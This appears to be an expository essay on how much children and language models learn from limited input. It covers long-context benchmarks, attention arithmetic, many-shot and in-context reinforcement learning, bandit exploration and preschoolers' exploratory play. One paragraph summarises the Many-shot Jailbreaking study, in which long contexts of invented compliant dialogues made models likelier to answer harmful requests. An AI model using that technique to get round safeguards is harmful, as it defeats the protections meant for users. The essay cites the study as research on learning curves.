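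Ten bits a second over 58 million waking seconds comes to about 72 million bytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. Neither number measures learning, since LeCun's includes every flicker of light that the nerve transmits, and the smaller one describes what practised adults do in a task. A child watching a dog may learn a lot without choosing any action. The amount a child could usefully learn from must lie between the two numbers, but that range is too wide to support many conclusions.

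### What head-camera recordings contain

Training a model on recordings of what a child sees and hears gives more direct evidence of what that input contains. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one Australian child wore at times between six and 25 months old. The footage covered about 1% of the child's waking life in that period. They trained a neural network from scratch to match video frames with about 37,500 utterances that people were saying at those moments.

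The network then had to pick the picture that matched a word, such as "ball", from a set of four. Across 22 words, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet scored 67%. With unfamiliar pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, the child-trained network scored about 35%.

A small sample of one child's experience therefore contains enough regularity for a network to link some common words to things without any built-in knowledge of language. The words were mostly names of visible objects, though, and the network received written transcripts, so it never had to find words in a stream of sound. The child had also made the task easier by looking at things and picking them up.

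Transcripts of head-camera video carry less information than the video itself. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained text models on such transcripts from 20 English-speaking families. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, one model scored 55% on average when trained on a single family's transcripts and 67% when trained on all 20 families'. On a test of basic world knowledge, such as whether a described event is plausible, it stayed at chance, 50%. More data might have helped, since the 20 families together supplied only 2.8 million tokens, less than a year of talk for one child. But a transcript of "put it there" would still leave out what "it" was and where it went.

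### How the comparison depends on the unit

A context window can also hold sound and video. Google reported in 2024 that a million tokens of Gemini 1.5 Pro's window could hold 11 hours of audio or one hour of video, sampled at one frame a second. A million tokens can therefore hold about one waking day as sound, or two months as a transcript. The table compares a million tokens with the first four years of life, using 12,300 words a day and LeCun's 16,000 hours.

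| Unit | Four years of childhood | A million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 18 million | 750,000 | 24 |
| Bits, at 10 a second for the child and one a letter for text | 580 million | 4 million | 140 |
| Hours of audio | 16,000 | 11 | 1,500 |
| Hours of video | 16,000 | 1 | 16,000 |
| Bytes, from the optic nerves and as text | 115 trillion | 4 million | 29 million |

A child takes in more over four years than a million-token window holds, whatever the unit, but the size of the difference varies. In words, the difference is small enough that a 10-million-token window would hold more than four years of talk at Frank's lower bound.

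A pretraining set of ten trillion tokens contains about 400,000 times as many words as a four-year-old has heard. As text, it takes up about 40 trillion bytes, a third of what LeCun estimates the child's optic nerves have carried. So children learn from far less language than models do, but not from less data of every kind.

Blind children receive almost none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes, yet they still learn to talk and reason. This is evidence against attributing children's learning efficiency to the amount of visual input. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that comparisons between people and models should include blind and deafblind people and count the images in models' training data.

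A byte count also doesn't account for repetition. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and families say much the same things at breakfast every day. LeCun considers this redundancy useful because a learner can train itself by predicting one part of a scene from another. But a thousand hours in one kitchen contain much less variety than a thousand hours of film.

Byte counts also leave out the link between input and action. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) harnessed pairs of kittens to a small carousel, so that one walked and its steps carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, so their byte counts were the same, and they spent the rest of their time in the dark. The walkers learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop, but the passengers did not. Kittens are only a rough guide to children, but a child who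 drops a spoon again and again is also choosing what to see next. A model can make such choices when it works through a series of attempts, but not when it reads a fixed document.

Prior learning makes the largest difference to what a given amount of input can teach. A child would take about eight days to hear as many words as the Kalamang grammar book contains. A newborn in a Kalamang family understands none of the language by then, while a pretrained model given the book can translate simple sentences.

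## How much of a long context a model can use

A model can often accept far more text than it can use. During 2026 the best models closed much of this gap on tests of finding information in long text, but tests that require several linked steps have been harder.

### Scores in 2026

OpenAI's MRCR test hides near-identical pieces of writing in a long artificial conversation, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs (an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*). The eight-needle version has eight answers to the same request. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the requested piece.

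The March figures in this table come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the September figures come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

| Model | Input length in tokens | Eight-needle score | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | March 2026 |
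| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | September 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI may have overcome one of the continuing problems with long contexts.

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the context with a list of one-way links between points. In the easier task, the model names every point that links directly to a given one. In the harder task, it starts at one point and names every point a set number of steps away, so it has to find the links for one step before it can look for the next. The score, F1, penalises both omitted points and wrong ones.

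In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the easier task with a million tokens of input, according to Agentpedia, a website about AI models. On the harder task it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.3 on the easier task and 68.1 on the harder one. Since both tasks use the same kind of text at the same length, most of the difference in scores must come from the linked steps.

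Anthropic has since changed its main long-context test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports only ProgramBench, in which the model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, in runs of up to a million tokens, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. This task is closer to real work than the test with tapir poems, but a model that loses track of something can run the program again or reopen its own files. ProgramBench is therefore a weaker measure of how well a model uses what is already in its context.

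### How a transformer finds things in its context

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with its own attention heads. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The key is like the label on a folder and the value is like its contents, while the query describes the information relevant to the current token. The model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has processed so that it does not have to recompute them.

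When a new token arrives, each head does the following:

1. It computes the new token's query.
2. It compares the query with every stored key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A better match gives a higher score.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds them all up and passes the result on.

The third step uses this formula, in which each score has already been divided by the square root of the length of the key:

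weight of token i = e^(score of i) / Σ e^(score of j)

An attention head divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens it can attend to, so irrelevant tokens take weight from relevant ones, even if each takes very little. Suppose only one token is relevant, and its attention score is 10 points above each of the others. It gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000, and only 2% among a million.

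A model can compensate by making its scores more extreme. To keep half the weight, the relevant token needs a lead of 6.9 points over 1,000 others and 13.8 over a million, so a context a thousand times longer requires only twice the lead. Tokens that resemble the relevant one are a bigger problem, since their scores are high too. *UNREAL* (2026) compared random passages with the same number of passages that a search system picked as similar to the question. The similar ones lowered a model's accuracy more, although the right passage was always present.

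This design lets learning build up within a context. Each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so a model that has processed the definition of "tebbin" can use it when processing a later sentence about morling a tebbin. However, if a later page changes the meaning of an early one, the model cannot revise what it stored for the early page. It can only use both pages or write a correction, which becomes part of the context.

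The number of layers also limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it produces its next token. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers. For a longer chain of reasoning, a model has to write down intermediate results and use them as new input.

### What a stored token costs

The memory a model needs for each token in its context is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

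For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores a key and a value in each of the 8 key-value heads in each of its 32 layers. Each key or value is 128 numbers, usually stored in 2 bytes each, so a token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes. The model's full window of 131,072 tokens would take up about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the 16 gigabytes taken up by its 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each.

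A token of English text is about four characters long, so the model uses about 33,000 times as much memory for it as the text itself takes up. In pretraining, the weights take up far less memory than the text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves roughly a thousandth of a byte of weights per token. The model cannot store all of that text, so training forces it to find general patterns. The context does not force this, because the model can keep a thousand examples in full and look up the most similar one. This may partly explain why models given many examples often seem to consult them without working out a rule.

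Other designs save memory by storing less of the context. Some limit most layers to recent tokens, and others compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary. Both approaches may lose details needed to answer a later question.

### Effective context length

Hsieh and colleagues' *RULER* (2024) measured how far a model's real context falls short of its advertised one. It tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens on tasks such as finding several planted items, following a chain of variables and picking out the most frequent words. It defined a model's effective context length as the longest input at which its average score stays above 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens.

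All the models had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. GPT-4 had an advertised window of 128,000 tokens and an effective length of 64,000. The ranking is now out of date, but the definition of effective length is still useful. By that definition, a model's effective length also depends on the test, and a harder task or a higher pass mark makes it shorter.

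The easiest task is finding one planted sentence, as in Greg Kamradt's 2023 "needle in a haystack" test. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the sentence usually has nothing to do with the surrounding text, which makes it stand out. Nearly all the models tested on RULER found such sentences perfectly but got worse at the other tasks as the input grew.

Models have more trouble finding a sentence in a long context when the question shares no words with it. Ali Modarressi and colleagues built the NoLiMa benchmark (2025) to test this. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the planted sentence places Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on very short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Modarressi and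 colleagues defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which it kept at least 85% of its short-input score, which was 8,000 tokens for GPT-4o. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half their short-input scores.

Small models still have this problem. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. On ordinary question answering, where the question and the text share more wording, it fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Adjusting the model's representation of token positions based on the question raised its NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%. Evidently, the unadjusted model often failed to attend to the relevant information in its context.

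*One Thousand and One Pairs* tested whether models could understand a novel as well as find sentences in it. People who had read recently published novels wrote pairs of claims about them, one true and one false, that differed in a small detail. A model had to judge both claims correctly to score, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8%. Models did much better when a single sentence was enough to judge a claim than when they had to consider the whole book. They also did worse on speculative fiction, which often has invented worlds with their own rules. This weakness with invented worlds matters more for learning than the overall score, although all of these models are now more than two years old.

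### Position and "context rot"

How well a model uses information can depend on where it appears in the context, as well as on how much other text surrounds it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The model answered correctly 75.8% of the time when that document came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it was tenth. With no documents at all, it answered correctly 56.1% of the time, more often than when the answer was in the tenth document.

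People also recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. The resemblance is probably superficial, because a person recalling a list can no longer see it, while the model has every document available as it answers.

In July 2025 Kelly Hong and colleagues at Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI systems, popularised the term "context rot" in a report of that name. They tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks and varied only the length of the input. Performance became less reliable as inputs grew, even when the task was to copy out a string of repeated words with one different word in it. When models had to answer a question using a sentence planted in the input, performance fell faster if the question and the sentence were less alike in meaning. Models also answered questions about past conversations with a user clearly better when given only the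 relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when given the full history of about 113,000 tokens.

Researchers disagree about why models perform worse on longer inputs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which extends NoLiMa to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentences they relied on, attributes the problem to retrieval. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models solved fewer problems as inputs grew, even when they could recite all the relevant information perfectly. The loss remained when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and even when they prevented the models from attending to it. Both findings could be true of different tasks, and better retrieval will not be enough for any tasks where the second holds.

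One remedy in that study was to have the model copy out the relevant passages before solving the problem, which turned a long-context problem into a short-context one. *UNREAL* likewise reports that on LOFT, a set of long-context tasks, reading selected passages gave better answers than reading everything.

### Learning curves with many examples

A learner that profits from experience should keep improving as examples accumulate. Cem Anil and colleagues (2024) measured the shape of this improvement in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, where they filled contexts with up to 256 invented dialogues in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The more dialogues a model saw, the more likely it was to comply itself. Harmless tasks gave curves of the same form:

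−log P(answer) ≈ C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability the model gives to the answer that fits the examples, and C, α and K are constants for a given model and task. If α is 0.5, the model needs four times as many examples to halve the part of its error that examples can remove. The curve flattens gradually, with no sudden cutoff. Larger models tended to have a higher α, so they learned faster from the same examples.

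Other tasks have less regular curves. In many-shot experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro was at first much less accurate at classifying sentiment when the labels were flipped, but with hundreds of examples or more it nearly matched its accuracy with ordinary labels. In another task, it had to state after each of 20 binary digits whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Its accuracy was still rising at 8,192 examples, and it beat a small transformer trained from scratch on 20 times as many. But when it summarised news articles from one collection, quality peaked at about 50 examples and then declined, and some summaries contained made-up dates.

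When accuracy rises with more examples, the model may mainly be using the most similar ones, as Bertsch and colleagues concluded, so the rise doesn't prove that the examples build on each other. They also found that grouping examples by label lowered accuracy. In the rule-learning experiments covered earlier, grouping related examples helped, so the best order seems to depend on whether the examples in a group share a rule or only an answer.

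*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Kaijian Zou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tasks for which a model needs only the few examples most similar to the question from tasks for which it must draw on all of them. The best of the 12 models tested performed well on the first kind with up to 64,000 tokens, but many models' performance on the second kind dropped sharply at 16,000. Adding examples reliably improved classification and summarising but had no clear effect on translation and reasoning.

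### Using one skill to learn another

Children learn multiplication as repeated addition, which works only if they can already add. An equivalent test for a model would begin with a lesson on an invented operation on numbers, called dralling. A later lesson would define quorning as repeated dralling, and the model would then have to solve quorning problems.

The researchers would first give both lessons in a short context. If the model could not quorn, it would have failed to learn, and a larger window would make no difference. If it could, they would put half a million tokens of other material between the lessons. If it then failed, the problem would be capacity, since the same model had learned the same skill from the same words. They could find the cause by asking it to drall at the end of the long context. If it could no longer drall, it would have lost access to the early lesson. If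 it could drall but not quorn, it would still be able to use the early lesson but not build on it at that distance.

By this standard, GPT-4o's decline on NoLiMa was a failure of capacity, because it was nearly perfect on short inputs. Qwen3-4B, which *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* also tested, scored only 30.6% at 4,000 tokens, so most of its failures had little to do with a long context. Context length also had little to do with much of the failure on CL-bench, whose inputs typically filled only a small fraction of the tested models' windows. When adding examples stops improving a model's performance, researchers can check whether the examples are enough to determine the rule and whether the model does better with a well-chosen few. If it does better with those few than with all of them, the model has a capacity problem.

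The best recent evidence that models can build on earlier learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, which a later section describes. Later levels of a game add to the rules of earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model expressed each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of play. The model thus compressed what it had learned, although nothing in the context required it to. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and compacted long histories. With the standard harness it scored 62.7%, according to Willison. Much of its success therefore depended on being able to reuse its earlier work.

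Each of the games has only a few rules, and a person can learn it in one sitting. A school subject has far more parts, and pupils have to combine lessons from different years. ProgramBench is closer in scale, since a database system has many parts that depend on each other, but its pass rates reflect both what a model learned during the run and the programming skill it brought from training. A long version of the dralling test, with dozens of invented operations each defined by earlier ones, would separate the two. Researchers could plot how many operations a model can build on one another against the length of the context, then repeat the test with lessons that restate the earlier operations they need and compare the curves.

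## Learning from reward within a context

A reward indicates how well an attempt went, but it doesn't give the right answer, as an example does, or a rule, as an explanation does. The learner has to find out what would have gone better. Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error, normally by adjusting a network's weights. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed, so any improvement comes from the growing record of past attempts and rewards in the context.

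### Bandits and regret

The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round the learner picks one of several arms and receives a random reward, whose average depends on the arm. It never finds out what reward the other arms would have given in that round. It therefore has to divide its rounds between exploiting the arm with the best record and exploring the rest.

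Regret measures what the learner loses by choosing worse arms:

regret = Σ (μ* − μ of the arm chosen)

The sum runs over all rounds, μ is an arm's average reward, and μ* is the average of the best arm.

Suppose a left button gives 1 point 40% of the time and a right button gives 1 point 60% of the time. A "greedy" learner presses each once, then always presses the one with the better average. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the left button gives a point on its first press and the right button does not, making their averages 1 and 0. The left button's average will fall towards 0.4 but can never reach 0, so the learner never presses the right button again. On average, it earns 0.2 points a round less than it would by pressing the right button, or about 200 points less over 1,000 rounds. Playing longer does not help, because the learner would have to press the right button again to discover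 its mistake.

A standard remedy, the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm (UCB), gives each arm a bonus for being little tried:

score = average reward + C × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the learner has chosen that arm, and C sets how much it explores. If C is 0.5 and, after ten rounds, the left button has given a reward on four of its nine presses, it scores 0.44 + 0.25, or about 0.70. The right button, pressed once without reward, scores 0 + 0.76, so UCB picks it next. Thompson sampling, another standard method, randomly draws a plausible average reward for each arm, based on the results so far, and picks the arm with the highest draw.

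### Training a transformer to learn by trial and error

A transformer can acquire trial-and-error learning by imitating another learner, as Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. Their method works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks, and save everything it observed, did and earned, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
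2. Train a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the stretch of history before it. The stretch has to be long enough to include some of the algorithm's improvement.
3. Fix the transformer's weights, put it in a new task with an empty context, and add its own actions and rewards to the context as it acts.

The source algorithm's behaviour gradually improves over its history. To predict the algorithm's next action well, the transformer has to work out what a slightly better version of the behaviour in its context would do. Once the transformer's own attempts fill the context, predicting the next action in the same way leads it to act slightly better than it did in those attempts.

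In a test called Dark Room, the learner starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and has 20 moves to find a hidden goal, which stays in the same place across attempts. Another version has a hidden key and a hidden door, which makes 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of these and came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new to it. It also needed less experience to learn than the source algorithm, although that algorithm ended up slightly better. A transformer trained only on expert runs failed to learn in most settings, since those runs contain no improvement to imitate. The context had to hold two to four attempts for the transformer to learn nearly as well as possible.

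Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer without learning histories. They showed it actions from a task, often chosen at random, with the resulting rewards, and trained it to predict the best action, which they could work out because they had made the tasks. This training never rewards exploration, yet their Decision-Pretrained Transformer matched UCB and Thompson sampling on new five-armed bandits. The model spreads its prediction over several arms when the context holds little evidence, so sampling an arm from it amounts to exploring, and the prediction narrows as results come in.

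The same model did well in a ten-by-ten Dark Room with goals it had not seen in training. Given records of random wandering that had earned 1.1 points on average, it earned 61.5. When the records included a visit to the goal, it took a direct path there.

DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on reward, without giving it the best actions to copy. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes the agent's training in a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks, 25 billion of which formed the training pool. Many tasks have hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. The agent gets several trials at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and its memory carries over from one trial to the next.

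On 1,000 test tasks outside the training set, extra trials improved the agent's score in more than 80% of cases. It typically tried combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. On 30 hand-made tasks, both the agent and human players improved over repeated trials, and on most tasks the agent improved at least as steeply. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Unlike the human players, the agent could not solve a task that required using one object to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in its training.

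"Human timescale" describes only the inner loop. The agent first trained for 100 billion steps, which is at least a century of continuous play at the environment's 30 frames a second. Its training also depended on a curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the edge of its ability, and it adapted much less well when the training tasks were chosen at random.

### Language models on bandit problems

Language models train mostly on text, so they might not explore at all. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits presented as coloured buttons. In the main test, the best of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a plain list of past results, GPT-4 made the greedy learner's mistake in more than 60% of runs, dropping the best button early on and never choosing it again.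 With some other prompts, it pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the best.

The only set-up that worked replaced the list with each button's average reward and number of presses, hinted that exploring was worthwhile, and asked GPT-4 to reason before choosing. GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the 200 rounds in 3% of 40 runs. When the researchers restored the plain list and kept the rest, this happened in 12% of runs. The summary helped, but someone else had to compute it, and many real problems can't be summarized so simply.

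Newer models can do that bookkeeping themselves. An updated version of *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) reports that GPT-5-mini always identified the arm with the best record from a raw history, a task GPT-4 had struggled with. This tested only exploitation, because the model did not have to gather the evidence. On harder problems, where the best arm depended on changing circumstances, all the models did worse than simple linear regression, even when the true relation was not linear. They were more useful for exploration when there were very many options with meaningful descriptions, such as possible titles for a paper, because they could suggest a short list to try.

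The same knowledge can mislead a model. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compared arms with helpful and misleading names. With five arms, Qwen3-32B's regret after nine turns (lower is better) was 0.06 with helpful names and 0.97 with misleading ones. It tried only 1.1 different arms on average, so it usually kept to its first choice. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explored more, but its regret still rose from 0.09 to 0.60. In a bandit, a model has to try other arms to find out that its expectations are wrong, whereas a prompt with flipped labels shows this directly.

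Further training makes language models much better at bandits on average. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on 50-round bandits and tested them over 300 rounds. Their most successful method rewarded a model whenever its choice matched UCB's. The table compares the 7-billion-weight version with other learners, over 64 runs each.

| Learner | Rounds spent on the best arm | Runs that never chose it after round 150 |
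|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen before bandit training | 63.1% | 0% |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |

The trained model beat its teacher on average but more often abandoned the best arm for good. The difference in abandonment is only three runs in 64, though the model's written reasoning supports the finding. The model had replaced t in UCB's bonus with n + 1, so an arm's bonus no longer grew while the model was not choosing it. In the two-button example, the right button's score would stay at 0.42 however many rounds passed. If the left button kept giving a reward on 40% of presses, the model would ignore the right one for thousands of rounds. Chen and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which rounds that call for exploration are rare.

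### Language models that see their own scores

In a bandit task, the learner only has to find which arm gives the highest reward. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on richer tasks. Each prompt included all the model's previous answers to a problem, with a numerical score for each. The prompts alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best answer the model could give based on the scores. One task was the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can make (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 49% when it couldn't see its earlier attempts. Two methods using written self-criticism reached 47% and 44%.

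In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 scored its own work by rating, after each step, how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments described in text, the environment supplied the rewards, and the method beat the alternatives by about 20%. Its advantage was less consistent in competition mathematics. On one contest, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of problems with the method and at most 23% with self-criticism. But on another contest, with the model's extended reasoning switched on, one self-criticism method did slightly better.

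Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context. The models also did significantly worse when they were asked for different answers but given no scores. The researchers concluded that the models were performing reinforcement learning.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested that conclusion by having Qwen-3.5-9B accumulate attempts at programming problems and ScienceWorld tasks with true, reversed, random or no rewards. A model that relied on rewards should get worse when they are reversed, but Qwen improved well beyond fresh attempts in all four conditions, with nearly identical learning curves.

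They then held the past attempts fixed and compared six models on programming problems. True rewards beat both random and reversed rewards in only 14 of the 360 model-problem pairs. In 133 pairs the model improved without needing true rewards, and in 213 it did not improve. Counting ties as insensitivity to rewards may understate their effect, since a model that solves a problem under every condition cannot show a difference.

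Another measurement, which avoids that difficulty, is how often new programs copy past ones. Showing the model ten past programs, even without scores, raised the share of new programs that copied one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Without scores, the model reproduced the worst program more often than the best (3.1% versus 1.8%). With true scores, it reproduced the worst 2.5% of the time and the best 3.0%. The model responded to the rewards in the right direction, but Kwon and colleagues estimate that the effect of the rewards was about 14% as large as that of simply having the program in the context. Even scrambled attempts helped about as much as real ones, provided they belonged to the right task. This closely resembles Min and colleagues' finding that random labels did little harm.

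The two studies' results are hard to reconcile fully because both used ScienceWorld and both removed information about reward. Model size may explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues' main results came from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, while Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, with GPT-5-mini among the strongest. Small models also ignored flipped labels that larger ones followed. Repeating the reversed-reward test on the strongest current models would show whether sensitivity to reward also grows with model size. Until then, a rising score over repeated attempts is weak evidence that a language model is learning from the rewards.

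### Why training can produce this ability

The theory is fairly clear for transformers trained to imitate. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a common framework for Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, and proves that such training yields a model that behaves like the algorithm it imitates. Lee and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer is equivalent to posterior sampling if it fits its training data exactly. Posterior sampling picks a task at random, according to how probable each task is given the history, and takes the action that would be best in that task. This extends the Bayesian account of in-context learning to choosing actions.

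The bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of attempts. With four times as many attempts, it only doubles, so the bound on average regret per attempt halves. The bound also contains a factor C, the largest ratio of any task's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. If a task appears in testing but never appeared in training, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

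The Adaptive Agent's kind of training is harder to explain, because it supplies no learning algorithm to copy. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple case, in which a transformer has to predict how much reward will follow from a given state. A classic method for this, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate using the next one:

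error = reward + γ × (estimate for next state) − (estimate for current state)

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. If the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the next estimate is 6 and γ is 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. The method then raises the current estimate by some fraction of that error.

Earlier work had found that training a transformer on many such problems produced weights that make each layer carry out one round of these corrections. Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that no other weights achieve a lower training loss, and that the predictions approach the true values as layers are added. Training that only rewards accurate predictions can therefore favour a network that learns as it runs. The proof covers a simplified form of attention and the prediction of rewards, but not the choice of actions. It also does not guarantee that training will find these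 weights.

The paper argues that networks must be running a learning process because they succeed on tasks that reverse their training. Its example is a ten-armed bandit from Laskin and colleagues, in which odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in testing. The distilled transformer did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed problems, which rules out a fixed preference for odd arms. But about 5% of the training problems favoured even arms, so these problems were 19 times as common in testing as in training, and Lee and colleagues' factor C would be 19. A Bayesian learner could overcome prior odds of 19 to 1 with a few rewards. A stricter test would remove all problems that favour even arms from training.

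### Dependence on outside rewards and on the history

Every bandit and simulated world above came with a reward that its designers had defined. Outside such settings, as Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TR-ICRL*, a model usually has no access to the right answers, which makes estimating the reward a central difficulty. Scoring itself helped GPT-4.1 in the Game of 24, where judging whether the remaining numbers can make 24 is easier than finding the whole solution. Song and colleagues expect self-scoring to have a lower ceiling than outside feedback. A model that cannot tell a sound proof from a flawed one would be improving towards its own mistakes. (The next section turns to games in which the learner also has to work out what the goal is.)

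The improvement also depends on keeping the history. Laskin and colleagues' transformer receives only a fixed number of recent steps as input, so older attempts drop out as new ones arrive. The Adaptive Agent loses what it learned during a series of trials when the series ends. A person who has worked out which two objects to combine can start with the solution the next day, but the agent has to discover it again.

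## Exploring without instructions in children and in models

Unlike the learners in the previous section, who received a score for each attempt, young children often play with no score and no instructions. Psychologists have studied what children choose to investigate in such play, and whether those choices could help them learn. Since March 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 games have tested AI models on a related problem, in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal.

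### Toys that children cannot yet explain

If two possible causes always occur together, an observer can't tell which one produces which effect. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) tested whether preschoolers notice this. They showed 64 children, aged four to nearly six, a red box with two levers that made a duck and a straw puppet pop up. In one group of 16, the child and the experimenter always pressed the levers at the same moment, so the child could not know which lever moved which figure. Children in the three other groups also saw each lever work separately. The experimenter then put out a new yellow box with one lever and left the child to play with either box for a minute.

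Children normally prefer a new toy. Of the three groups that had seen the levers work separately, two played significantly longer with the new yellow box, and the third divided its time about equally between the boxes. The children who had only seen the levers pressed together played longer with the familiar red box. During that minute of play, 12 of these 16 children pressed each lever separately, which was enough to reveal what each one did.

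The three comparison groups ruled out several other explanations. In one, the figures popped up as often as for the children who saw only joint presses. In another, the child never pressed a lever alone, so not having tried the red box alone could not explain its greater appeal. But most of the children were visitors to a science museum, who may be unusually keen to explore. Schulz and Bonawitz also did not check whether the children learned which lever did what.

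Children also investigate things that contradict their expectations. In *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration* (2015), Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds toys that seemed to pass through a wall or hover in the air. The babies then explored those toys more than new ones. They tended to explore in ways that suited what had surprised them, banging a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and dropping one that had seemed to hover.

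*Word, thought, and deed* reports a similar pattern in four studies of children averaging four years old, who explored more when an object's effects conflicted with what its kind suggested. Older children's exploration also depends on their own theories, so the same demonstration can interest one child more than another. *How is children's exploratory play influenced by evidence conflicting with their theory?* (Van Schijndel and Raijmakers, 2010) describes an experiment by Bonawitz, Lim and Schulz in which six- and seven-year-olds were more likely to play with a balance toy after seeing evidence against their own theory of balancing.

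### Choosing actions that separate possible causes

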